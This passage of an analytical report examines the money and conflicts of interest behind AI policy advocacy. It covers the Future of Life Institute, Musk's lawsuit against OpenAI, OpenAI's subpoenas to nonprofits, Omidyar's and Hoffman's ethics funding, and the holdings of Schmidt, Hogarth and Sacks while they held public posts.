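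By then the institute had been lobbying in Brussels for almost two years. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a tool for screening job applicants faced strict rules, while a general-purpose model with many uses might escape them. The institute argued that the law should cover general-purpose models directly. Kindora also lists a $120,000 grant from the institute to The Future Society, a think tank, for advocacy on the Act. The entry is under 2024, though the database's dates are unreliable.

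The final Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. This is the institute's best claim to have changed a law. Member states were discussing such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which supports the claim. But the gap in the draft was easy to see, other organizations also pointed it out, and ChatGPT would probably have forced lawmakers to close it. The institute may have helped most in late 2023, when it campaigned against an attempt by France, Germany and Italy to replace the binding rules with self-regulation.

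### From research grants to mass campaigns

In October 2025 the institute moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Musk did not sign the statement, but its signatories included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

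The institute then sought to build a broad coalition in 2026. Trade unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America. Ekō, an online campaign group, attacks both Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, its petition for the declaration.

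The accounts show the same change. The institute spent $1.9 million on marketing and communications in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and $5.8 million in 2025. It now has more than 35 full-time staff. Grants to other charities remain its largest expense, at $26.7 million in 2025, but some of its earlier grants supported causes that have little to do with the declaration, such as the consequences of nuclear war and the conservation of biodiversity. Because Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, the institute did not need his consent to change its emphasis.

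Evidence that the campaigns work is thin so far. The institute regularly grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, which gives them a reason to improve. However, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported the institute's own finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. After the US midterm elections in November, the institute titled a statement on the Senate results "The pro-human movement is winning", but voters had many reasons for their choices. The coalition itself is a more solid result, because unions and churches can keep pressing legislators even if the institute runs out of money.

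### Musk leaves OpenAI and returns as a rival

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, eleven months after his pledge to the institute, and contributed $38 million to OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would prevent a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. It later said that he had wanted control of the organization and had not got it.

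Musk registered a company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Less than two weeks later the institute published the pause letter with his signature on it. The public did not learn of xAI until April, and Musk formally launched it in July. People who read the letter in March therefore did not know that one of its most famous signatories was about to compete with the laboratories he was asking to stop. A six-month halt on models stronger than GPT-4 would not have held xAI back, since it had no model, and would have given it six months to catch up.

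In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. He said the decision was a tough call. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI, as it was then building one of the world's largest AI computing centres. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

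Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. During the suit, he tried to buy OpenAI for $97 billion and asked Mark Zuckerberg to help finance the bid, according to a court filing described in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). At the 2026 trial, he wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the company's for-profit arm. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

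On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Musk announced an appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. But the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because Musk's deadline for suing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, Fortune (2026) reported.

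### Sincerity or rivalry?

Much of Musk's record could be explained either by fear of AI or by a desire to beat OpenAI. Only events that fit one explanation better than the other can help distinguish between them.

| Event | If Musk mainly fears dangerous AI | If he mainly wants to beat his rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 gift to the institute | Expected | Unexpected, as he had no AI laboratory |
| 2023 pause letter | Expected | Expected, as a newcomer gains time |
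| Founding xAI | Odd, unless he trusts only himself | Expected |
| Support for SB 1047 | Expected | Unclear, as the bill also covered xAI |
| Suit against OpenAI | Expected | Expected |
| Bid to buy OpenAI | Odd, unless he trusts only himself | Expected |
| No signature on the 2025 statement | Odd | Expected |

Musk's 2015 gift is good evidence that he was sincere then, because it paid for university research that anyone could use, when he had little to gain from it commercially. His endorsement of SB 1047 is also evidence of sincerity, but weaker than it may seem, because endorsing a bill that may never become law requires as little sacrifice as Tallinn's interviews do.

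Both sides overstate the lawsuit's value as evidence. Musk's supporters can point out that the $150 billion would have gone to a charity and not to him, but xAI would still gain customers and staff if a court took that much from OpenAI and broke up its business. OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that the suit was a tactic to slow a rival, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* comments that the timing of Musk's filings did little to dispel this. Other cases look similar. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, as the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. In September Musk moved to drop his App Store case against Apple but kept the part against OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026).

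xAI's handling of its own models is more informative, since Musk controls the company and can make it more careful if he chooses. In the institute's July 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Anthropic came first with a C+. Someone whose main concern was safety would be unlikely to accept that result from his own company. The most likely explanation is that Musk believes AI is dangerous, and most dangerous in other people's hands. He can sincerely believe this and still act as a ruthless competitor would.

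The failing grade also shows that the institute has not protected Musk, who paid for its first grants. It now refuses his company's money by name, which it could do because by 2021 it no longer needed his funding.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. In early August 2025, it served two subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on the AI policy group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Hayden Field of The Verge counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas from OpenAI, including the Future of Life Institute, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation.

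The suspicion had some basis. Musk had just tried to recruit Zuckerberg for a takeover of OpenAI, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that it is normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena.

Published accounts do not show that OpenAI found the ties to Musk or Meta it was looking for, and the groups it targeted denied having any. Gizmodo reported that Calvin had no documents about funding from either to hand over. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, replied that his group had never taken money from Musk and had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked saintly by comparison.

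Encode had an indirect link to Musk through the Future of Life Institute, which had given it money and where Musk was an adviser, as a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted. But the institute's finances make it very unlikely that a meaningful share of this money came from Musk. The institute had only $2.4 million left at the end of 2020. In 2021 all its donors other than Buterin gave less than $5 million, under 1% of the total, so even if Musk gave all of that, Buterin had paid for nearly everything the institute did afterwards.

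OpenAI also asked for much more than funding records. Johnston said it wanted his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Kwon's explanation justifies a question about Musk's money, but not this request, which has little to do with who funds the group. A large company can easily make requests that are too broad, but a group with a handful of staff may have to stop work to answer them. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

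The groups' public tax returns don't have to name donors, so OpenAI could not have settled the matter by reading them. The groups could have made the accusation much harder to defend by listing their large donors before anyone asked, including the donors behind any foundation that funded them.

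## Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman's money for AI ethics and civil society

The donors described so far mostly fear that people will lose control of AI. Many of their critics would rather governments dealt with harms that AI already causes, such as biased policing, surveillance and lost jobs. These critics also rely on technology fortunes. Two of their early funders were Pierre Omidyar, who founded the auction site eBay, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn (a different Hoffman criticized Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI). In 2017 each put $10 million into the same fund for AI ethics. Since then, Omidyar's organization has mostly backed groups that want to restrain technology companies, while Hoffman has invested in AI companies and argued for them.

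### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

The fund started in January 2017 with $27 million, of which $20 million came from Hoffman and Omidyar Network, Omidyar's philanthropic organization. GeekWire listed the other contributions as $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million each from the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation, whose wealth came from the computer company Hewlett-Packard.

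The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were the anchor institutions and received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Seven other groups shared the rest, including the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society and the digital rights group Access Now.

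The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, later commissioned an evaluation. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) found that the fund had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees in three ways:

- $14.5 million in annual grants to the two anchor centres;
- $8.1 million in 29 grants to organizations that the fund's director or the anchors found through their own networks;
- $750,000 in seven grants through an open competition on AI and news.

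Only about 3% of the money was therefore open to applicants nobody at the fund knew. The evaluators describe the approach as a "Silicon Valley mindset" of deciding quickly without an overly formal process. This saves time but strengthens the selection effect, because people tend to know others who think as they do.

The anchor institutions used their grants for research, teaching and contact with officials. In *Ethics and Governance of AI at Berkman Klein* (2019), the Berkman Klein Center reports that it briefed officials from the offices of 36 state attorneys general on AI and privacy. It also advised an expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles. The Media Lab ran the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A member of the German commission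 that wrote ethical guidelines for such cars said the research was important in drafting them.

About a quarter of the grantees linked their work to specific changes in policy or company practice. The government changes were all local and in the United States. They include a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts, where the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned for limits, and a New York City law on police surveillance that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had worked on. The grantees reported these links themselves, and other groups campaigned for the same laws, so the reports are better evidence of what the fund supported than of what it achieved.

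### Ochigame's charge from inside the Media Lab

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, The Intercept published Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), which accuses the AI ethics field Ito had helped build of serving the technology industry.

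Ochigame sorts the possible rules for a controversial technology into three kinds:

1. No legal regulation, only voluntary principles.
2. Moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, without much loss of profit.
3. Restrictive regulation that limits or bans the technology.

Companies can accept either of the first two, and Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" limited the debate to them. On facial recognition, for example, Microsoft lobbied for bias tests in Washington state, while San Francisco and several other cities passed bans.

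Most of the inside evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the group in 2016, and the Media Lab joined it. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California law that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores, which are software estimates that help judges decide whether to jail people before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use the scores. One colleague complained in an email to Ito that the draft statement treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could solve.

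The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed in it. Ito shared some of the researchers' concerns, and told the hedge fund manager David Siegel that "they water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame says that at a meeting in January 2019, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

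Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to The Intercept's requests for comment, and the fund and Berkman Klein do not appear to have responded publicly. In response to criticism of its draft, the Partnership had added that many experts thought judges should never detain people based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", partly because none of the Partnership's major companies sold such scores.

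The emails are good evidence that an industry body softened the advice of its academic members. They are much weaker evidence against Omidyar and Hoffman, because they don't show either man asking for softer advice. Ochigame thought their money could have freed the lab, and told Ito that with tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors, the lab could afford to take a bold position. But Ito was also asking executives for money for MIT and for his own venture funds.

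The fund's grants contradict the broadest version of the charge. The ACLU's campaign against face surveillance sought restrictions of the third kind. Berkman Klein told Massachusetts legislators that risk scores could easily produce discriminatory results, but its letter with the Media Lab asked for a fuller study of their pros and cons rather than a ban.

Ochigame also calls AI ethics "a field conjured by a corporate lobby", which overstates the companies' role. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in software used by law enforcement, which gave academics reason to study the subject regardless of what Google wanted.

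A narrower criticism is better supported, that the fund mostly paid for people to study AI and gave much less to those trying to change the law. Universities received 80% of its money and advocacy groups 5%. Voluntary principles did multiply in these years. Hendrix (2022), in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, describes a paper by the media scholar Luke Munn, who pointed to more than 80 lists of AI principles and worried that many had no means of enforcement. Ochigame's account cannot show how common corporate influence was across the field, which later studies of scholars' funding tried to measure.

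### Omidyar Network and Humanity AI

Omidyar Network makes both grants and for-profit investments. The Associated Press describes it as left-leaning and among the best-financed organizations trying to reduce Silicon Valley's control over AI. In 2020 the network published papers on how governments could bring antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. In 2023 it joined the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and others in promising at least $200 million for the responsible use of AI (Beasley, 2023, *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*).

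A larger coalition followed in October 2025. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced that ten foundations, co-chaired by Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation, would spend $500 million over five years. Members choose their own grants but must fund at least one of five areas, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists as democracy, education, the protection of artists, work and personal security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund for the coalition.

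The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026, giving $8 million to 12 organizations, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for AI Now, the Partnership on AI, and TechEquity, which wants to hold technology companies accountable for economic harm. It also announces $3 million for AI Civics, a programme led by Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities use AI.

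The grant to the Partnership is awkward for a coalition that wants to reduce the industry's influence. Access Now, one of the first grantees of the 2017 fund, resigned from the Partnership in 2020 because it had not seen the member companies change their attitude. Humanity AI is funding some of the companies' harshest critics as well as a forum that includes the companies. That may be a sensible way to spread the risk, but the forum will have to change its members more than Access Now thought it had.

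In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited US non-profits to apply by 21 October for another $10 million for community-led projects. Together with the $8 million, this is less than 4% of the $500 million. Members' own grants also count towards the total. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave $2 million each to AI Now and the Brookings Institution. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much of the $500 million is new money, because several of these foundations were already funding work on AI.

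### What Omidyar owns

In March 2024, Omidyar Network also paid $1.5 million for shares in Anthropic, a frontier AI company, while the Ford Foundation paid $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*. ImpactAlpha discloses that Omidyar Network and Ford have sponsored its projects and that Ford has invested in it.

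Mike Kubzansky, then the organization's chief executive, hoped that investors who cared about Anthropic's mission could help hold the company to it. He mainly asked for workers to have a say when their employers introduced AI. Omidyar Network (2024) praised Anthropic's commitment to safety and presented the purchase partly as a response to "the governance failures at OpenAI".

This resembles Jaan Tallinn's case for investing in Anthropic in 2021, but it is weaker in two ways. Tallinn's money went to a young company that needed it, while Omidyar Network bought its shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so Anthropic received nothing from the sale. Amazon had also put $4 billion into the company by then. Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that he was "under no illusions" about how much influence the three foundations would have, and they obtained no special rights. Some other foundations declined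 to join because they could not see why Anthropic needed their money.

Anthropic did gain the approval of three respected foundations. The investors acknowledged that their names could make the company look better than it was, and said they would sell if it failed to live up to its values. Omidyar Network still presented the purchase on its website in April 2026.

If it has kept the shares, they are probably worth tens of millions of dollars, because Anthropic's valuation rose from roughly $18 billion in early 2024 to about $1 trillion after its stock market listing. That may be more than the $23.5 million in grants that Omidyar's charity, Omidyar Network Fund, awarded in 2025.

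Another part of the organization, such as an LLC, probably bought the shares, rather than the charity, Omidyar Network Fund. The charity's audited accounts show no purchases in 2024 in the category that normally covers directly held private shares. If so, Omidyar could have a personal as well as an institutional interest in the shares. He does not have to publish his private investments, so his total AI holdings are unknown.

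### Hoffman's companies and his defence of Anthropic

Hoffman sold LinkedIn to Microsoft in 2016 and joined Microsoft's board the next year, so he was a director of a large AI developer while the ethics fund was spending his $10 million. He was also an early funder of OpenAI and sat on its board until March 2023, when he left to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies.

By then Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, a chatbot company, with Suleyman, who had helped set up the Partnership on AI. In 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and paid Inflection to license its models. Hoffman had an interest on both sides of that deal. He is also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. In his 2025 book *Superagency*, written with Greg Beato, he argues that AI will give people more control over their lives if companies release it widely and correct problems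 as they appear.

In October 2025 Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of seeking regulatory capture. Hoffman said that Greylock had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", apparently a reference to Elon Musk's xAI.

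Hoffman had a past or present connection to three of the four companies he praised. He disclosed a conflict over Anthropic, but did not say how much of the company Greylock owned or what his own share might be worth. Readers needed that information to judge the size of the conflict.

Hoffman's politics could also explain his post. He is a prominent Democratic donor and might have defended any company that the administration attacked. Sacks replied by calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Hoffman was not simply opposing regulation, because Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law that requires more openness from leading AI developers. In Ochigame's scheme, that law is moderate regulation, which a large company can accept.

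### Do their recipients oppose them?

Hoffman's public arguments closely match his financial interests. He may well have invested in AI because he already believed in it, but his recent advocacy provides little evidence either way, since someone who cared only about returns could have written the same post. His $10 million for the ethics fund is better evidence, because it helped pay for campaigns that could hurt Microsoft's business.

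Omidyar's advocacy is less aligned with his known holdings. Strict rules for AI companies could reduce the value of Anthropic shares, and Humanity AI prioritizes open models over closed ones such as Anthropic's for projects that rely on AI models. But the potential loss is small. If his organization's stake is worth $50 million and new rules cut the share price by 10%, it would lose $5 million, a tiny fraction of what Tallinn would lose from the halt he wants.

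The ACLU's work is the clearest case of a recipient acting against a donor's business interests. It campaigned against government use of facial recognition while Hoffman was a director of Microsoft, which sold the technology. The pooled funding helped, because the ACLU did not have to ask Hoffman for its next grant. The Intercept, which Omidyar funded, published Ochigame's attack on a field that Omidyar had also paid to develop, and disclosed the connection. That took some independence, although the article mentions Omidyar only briefly and mostly criticizes Ito and the large companies.

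Pooling money can also create a new kind of dependence. AI Now has received money from both MacArthur and the Humanity AI fund, and these sources are not fully separate because MacArthur co-chairs the coalition behind the fund. A group that fell out with the coalition's leaders could lose support from several foundations at once.

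## Eric Schmidt, Ian Hogarth and David Sacks as investors in public posts

Omidyar and Hoffman didn't need anyone's permission to buy AI shares while paying for work on AI policy, but a technologist who takes an official post has to satisfy conflict-of-interest rules. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, kept investing in AI while he chaired a US commission on AI from 2018 to 2021. Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur and investor who took charge of his government's AI taskforce in 2023, agreed to sell AI holdings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser from January 2025 to March 2026, sold his best-known AI holdings but got permission to keep hundreds of others.

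### What US law asks of an official

The main American rule, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as the official's own. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

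A "particular matter" can be a contract with one company or a rule for one industry. Lawyers call the second kind a particular matter of general applicability. The statute does not cover broad policy that affects many different groups, such as income tax reform. Export rules for AI chips are clearly covered, but a national plan to get every business using AI may not be.

An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter (recusal), rely on an exemption for small holdings, or ask for a waiver. The usual waiver has three steps:

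1. The official describes the matter and fully discloses the financial interest to whoever made the appointment.
2. That person decides whether the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's work.
3. The decision goes into writing before the official acts.

A president's staff can therefore grant a waiver to a president's adviser. Members of advisory committees can get a different waiver, even for a serious conflict of interest, if the government's need for their services outweighs it.

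Many rich technologists enter government as special government employees, temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about half of a working year. Section 208 still applies to them, but unlike regular employees they may take private pay for time spent on government work, as Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress explained in a letter to Sacks (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

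### Schmidt's commission and his investments

Schmidt made his fortune running Google, which he joined as chief executive in 2001 but did not found. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and he became its chair while still on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, as well as Jason Matheny, then head of Georgetown's CSET. Some conflicts of interest were built into the commission because Congress wanted advice from people who built AI.

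The commission published its final report in March 2021. Its main recommendations were that the government should:

- make the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025;
- double non-defence spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026;
- subsidize American chip factories and, with allies, restrict China's access to chip-making equipment;
- train civil servants at a new digital academy;
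- oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons.

Congress adopted some of the commission's earlier proposals in the defence act that became law in January 2021. The same act set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for academic AI researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then provided about $52 billion for the chip industry and gave the National Science Foundation a technology directorate, a smaller version of an agency the commission had proposed. Congress did not create the academy, and research spending stayed far below $32 billion.

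The chip subsidies are the commission's most expensive success, but it was not solely responsible for them. Members of Congress introduced a chip bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage won the bill more votes than any report did. The commission probably had more effect on smaller provisions, for which its staff gave legislators ready-to-use text.

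CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Some were his own, and many came through venture funds he had helped finance. He also joined the Anthropic funding round that Jaan Tallinn led in May 2021, two months after the final report and several months before the commission closed. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules, and his spokeswoman said he had followed them all.

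Both statements can be true because the rules required little public disclosure from him. Part-time advisers normally list their holdings on a confidential form that government ethics lawyers read. The commission had also tried to work in private, until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that the commission had to follow the laws on open records and open meetings. Outsiders could then read its papers but still could not compare them with its chairman's investments.

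It is hard to show that Schmidt's investments in AI start-ups changed the advice of the commission he chaired. He had argued for more government spending on AI before he made most of them, and members with different interests approved the report. But Schmidt and the members who worked for cloud companies could all gain from more federal spending on AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence of impartiality than agreement among people with opposing interests would be.

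### The same work as a private project

When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. He chairs the project, and his philanthropy paid to start it. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became its chief executive, and the commission's vice chair, Robert Work, joined its board. The name recalls the Special Studies Project that Henry Kissinger directed for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s.

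The project still writes for presidents, and SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on AI Governance* proposes a coordinated data strategy, simpler rules for new technologies and fewer bureaucratic barriers to innovation. These proposals would suit an investor in AI companies, but Schmidt also recommended them as a public official, and many people without AI shares agree with them. A president who reads the memorandum cannot look up what the project's chairman owns, because private citizens do not file disclosure forms.

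In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt's charitable organization, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two White House science office employees by giving money to the Federation of American Scientists. More than a dozen officials in the office of about 140 people were associates of Schmidt. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, had warned colleagues about conflicts of interest because Schmidt had a financial stake in subjects the office handled.

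Schmidt's representatives replied that the office had long lacked money and that his organization was one of several funders helping to fill the gap. The first point is fair, since the science office has borrowed staff under presidents of both parties. The second does not address Wallace's concern about the funder's holdings, because having other contributors would not reduce them. Like the Horizon fellows in Congress, the two employees took instructions from the government. Section 208 applied to their finances but not to Schmidt's.

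### Hogarth sells his shares

Hogarth co-founded Songkick, a concert-alert service whose app and brand Warner Music bought in 2017. By then he was investing in AI start-ups. From 2018 he and another investor, Nathan Benaich, wrote an annual survey of the field, the *State of AI Report*.

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and could transform the world. He wrote that a few companies were racing to build it with almost no democratic oversight. He wanted governments to take the riskiest research out of private hands and move it to one highly secure site, which he called "the Island". His investments included Anthropic, so he was arguing against his own financial interest, though a newspaper essay was unlikely to cost him much.

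Two months later the British government appointed Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial budget of £100 million. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that the essay helped him get the job, although his survey had already made him known to officials.

The government announced that Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) or tools to make those models safe. The taskforce needed access to the leading companies' models, and a chair who owned part of one company would have had reason to treat its rivals differently. Hogarth kept his partnership in Plural, a venture firm that backs European start-ups. The usual British remedy is for officials to declare the interests they keep and stay out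 of decisions about them.

That condition turned out to be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $4 billion to $5 billion in the spring of 2023 and at around $1 trillion after it went public in 2026. If Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares at the earlier price, he gave up a gain of about 200 times their value, before adjusting for new shares issued in between. He could not have known this, but he had just written an essay about how powerful such companies might become.

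Selling removed his clearest personal interest, but his firm could still profit if Britain became a better place for AI start-ups. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208, so the conditions depended mostly on the department's willingness to enforce them.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks worked at the payments company PayPal with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. He then founded Yammer, a messaging service for businesses, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he started Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of start-ups. In 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Donald Trump at his home in San Francisco. When Trump's team offered him a job, he agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

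Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The Lever reported that in the first, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". By its wording, that waiver allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry, but not on a dispute involving one company he owned. His AI holdings became public only in June, when the White House posted a memo showing that he was selling stakes in companies such as Meta and Musk's xAI (Axios, 2025).

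The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell more than 99% of his holdings in companies that could pose a conflict of interest. He and Craft had also sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency positions. But The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments in his filings, held directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI.

The two sides classified the companies differently. White House lawyers counted only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. They put Palantir under software, although it advertises its products as AI, and 41 of the companies have "AI" in their names. The lawyers said that many of the software firms did not yet use AI in any important way, but that many probably would. The 99% figure therefore leaves out companies that the lawyers expected to become AI businesses.

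The newspaper's count has weaknesses too. By 2025 almost every software company advertised some AI feature, and a firm that adds a chatbot to its payroll program gains little from national AI policy. A $5,000 stake also counts the same as a $50 million one. Sacks's public filings do not give the dollar value of his remaining stakes, so outsiders cannot produce a better measure.

### When is an interest too small to matter?

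The crypto waiver shows how the legal test works for someone very rich. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks's share of BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, made up about 2.5% of his total assets, and his share of another company, Lightning Labs, about 1.1%. An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio describes Sacks as a billionaire. If his assets total $1 billion, his BitGo share is worth about $25 million, and a new law that raised BitGo's value by a fifth would gain him about $5 million. That is 0.5% of his wealth, but more than most officials earn in a career.

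Measuring an interest against the official's wealth makes some sense, since $5 million is less likely to sway a billionaire than a civil servant. But it means that the richer an adviser is, the more money he can have at stake in his own decisions. It can also miss the combined effect of many small holdings. If someone with $1 billion had 400 AI stakes, each worth 0.05% of his fortune, each would pass as insubstantial. Together they would be worth $200 million, and a policy that raised the price of AI start-ups by 10% would increase their value by $20 million.

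BitGo stood to gain from the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price) that Sacks promoted in 2025. BitGo told customers that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules, and applied for a stock market listing two months after the bill passed. Craft's 7.8% stake in BitGo was worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That is probably right, but a law can help a whole industry without naming any company, and the White House had waived this kind of conflict.

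### Did his AI policies pay him?

The case is less clear for chip exports. Sacks worked to remove Biden-era limits on sales abroad, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion, while some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips. In July, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Trump to allow chip sales to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

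The New York Times reasons that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help Sacks's investments. His spokeswoman replied that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. Exports could arguably hurt his investments, because American start-ups compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, so an investor who thought only of his start-ups might have preferred to keep the chips in the United States.

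Sacks's campaign against state AI laws fits his portfolio more closely. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks helped write, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered "onerous". OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 sets of rules "a startup killer". If Andreessen is right, the order helps the kind of company Craft invests in. Sacks also clearly believes in light regulation, and he may well have chosen his investments because of that belief. Because of the waiver, he did not have to show whether the belief or the investments came first.

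Apart from shares, Sacks could also profit from *All-In*, a podcast on technology and politics that he continued to co-host. Four cabinet secretaries gave interviews on it in the spring of 2025. Tickets to its annual conference brought in roughly $21 million that year, up from $15 million. He gave up the podcast's revenue from AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could still earn money from ticket sales and a $1,200 *All-In* tequila.

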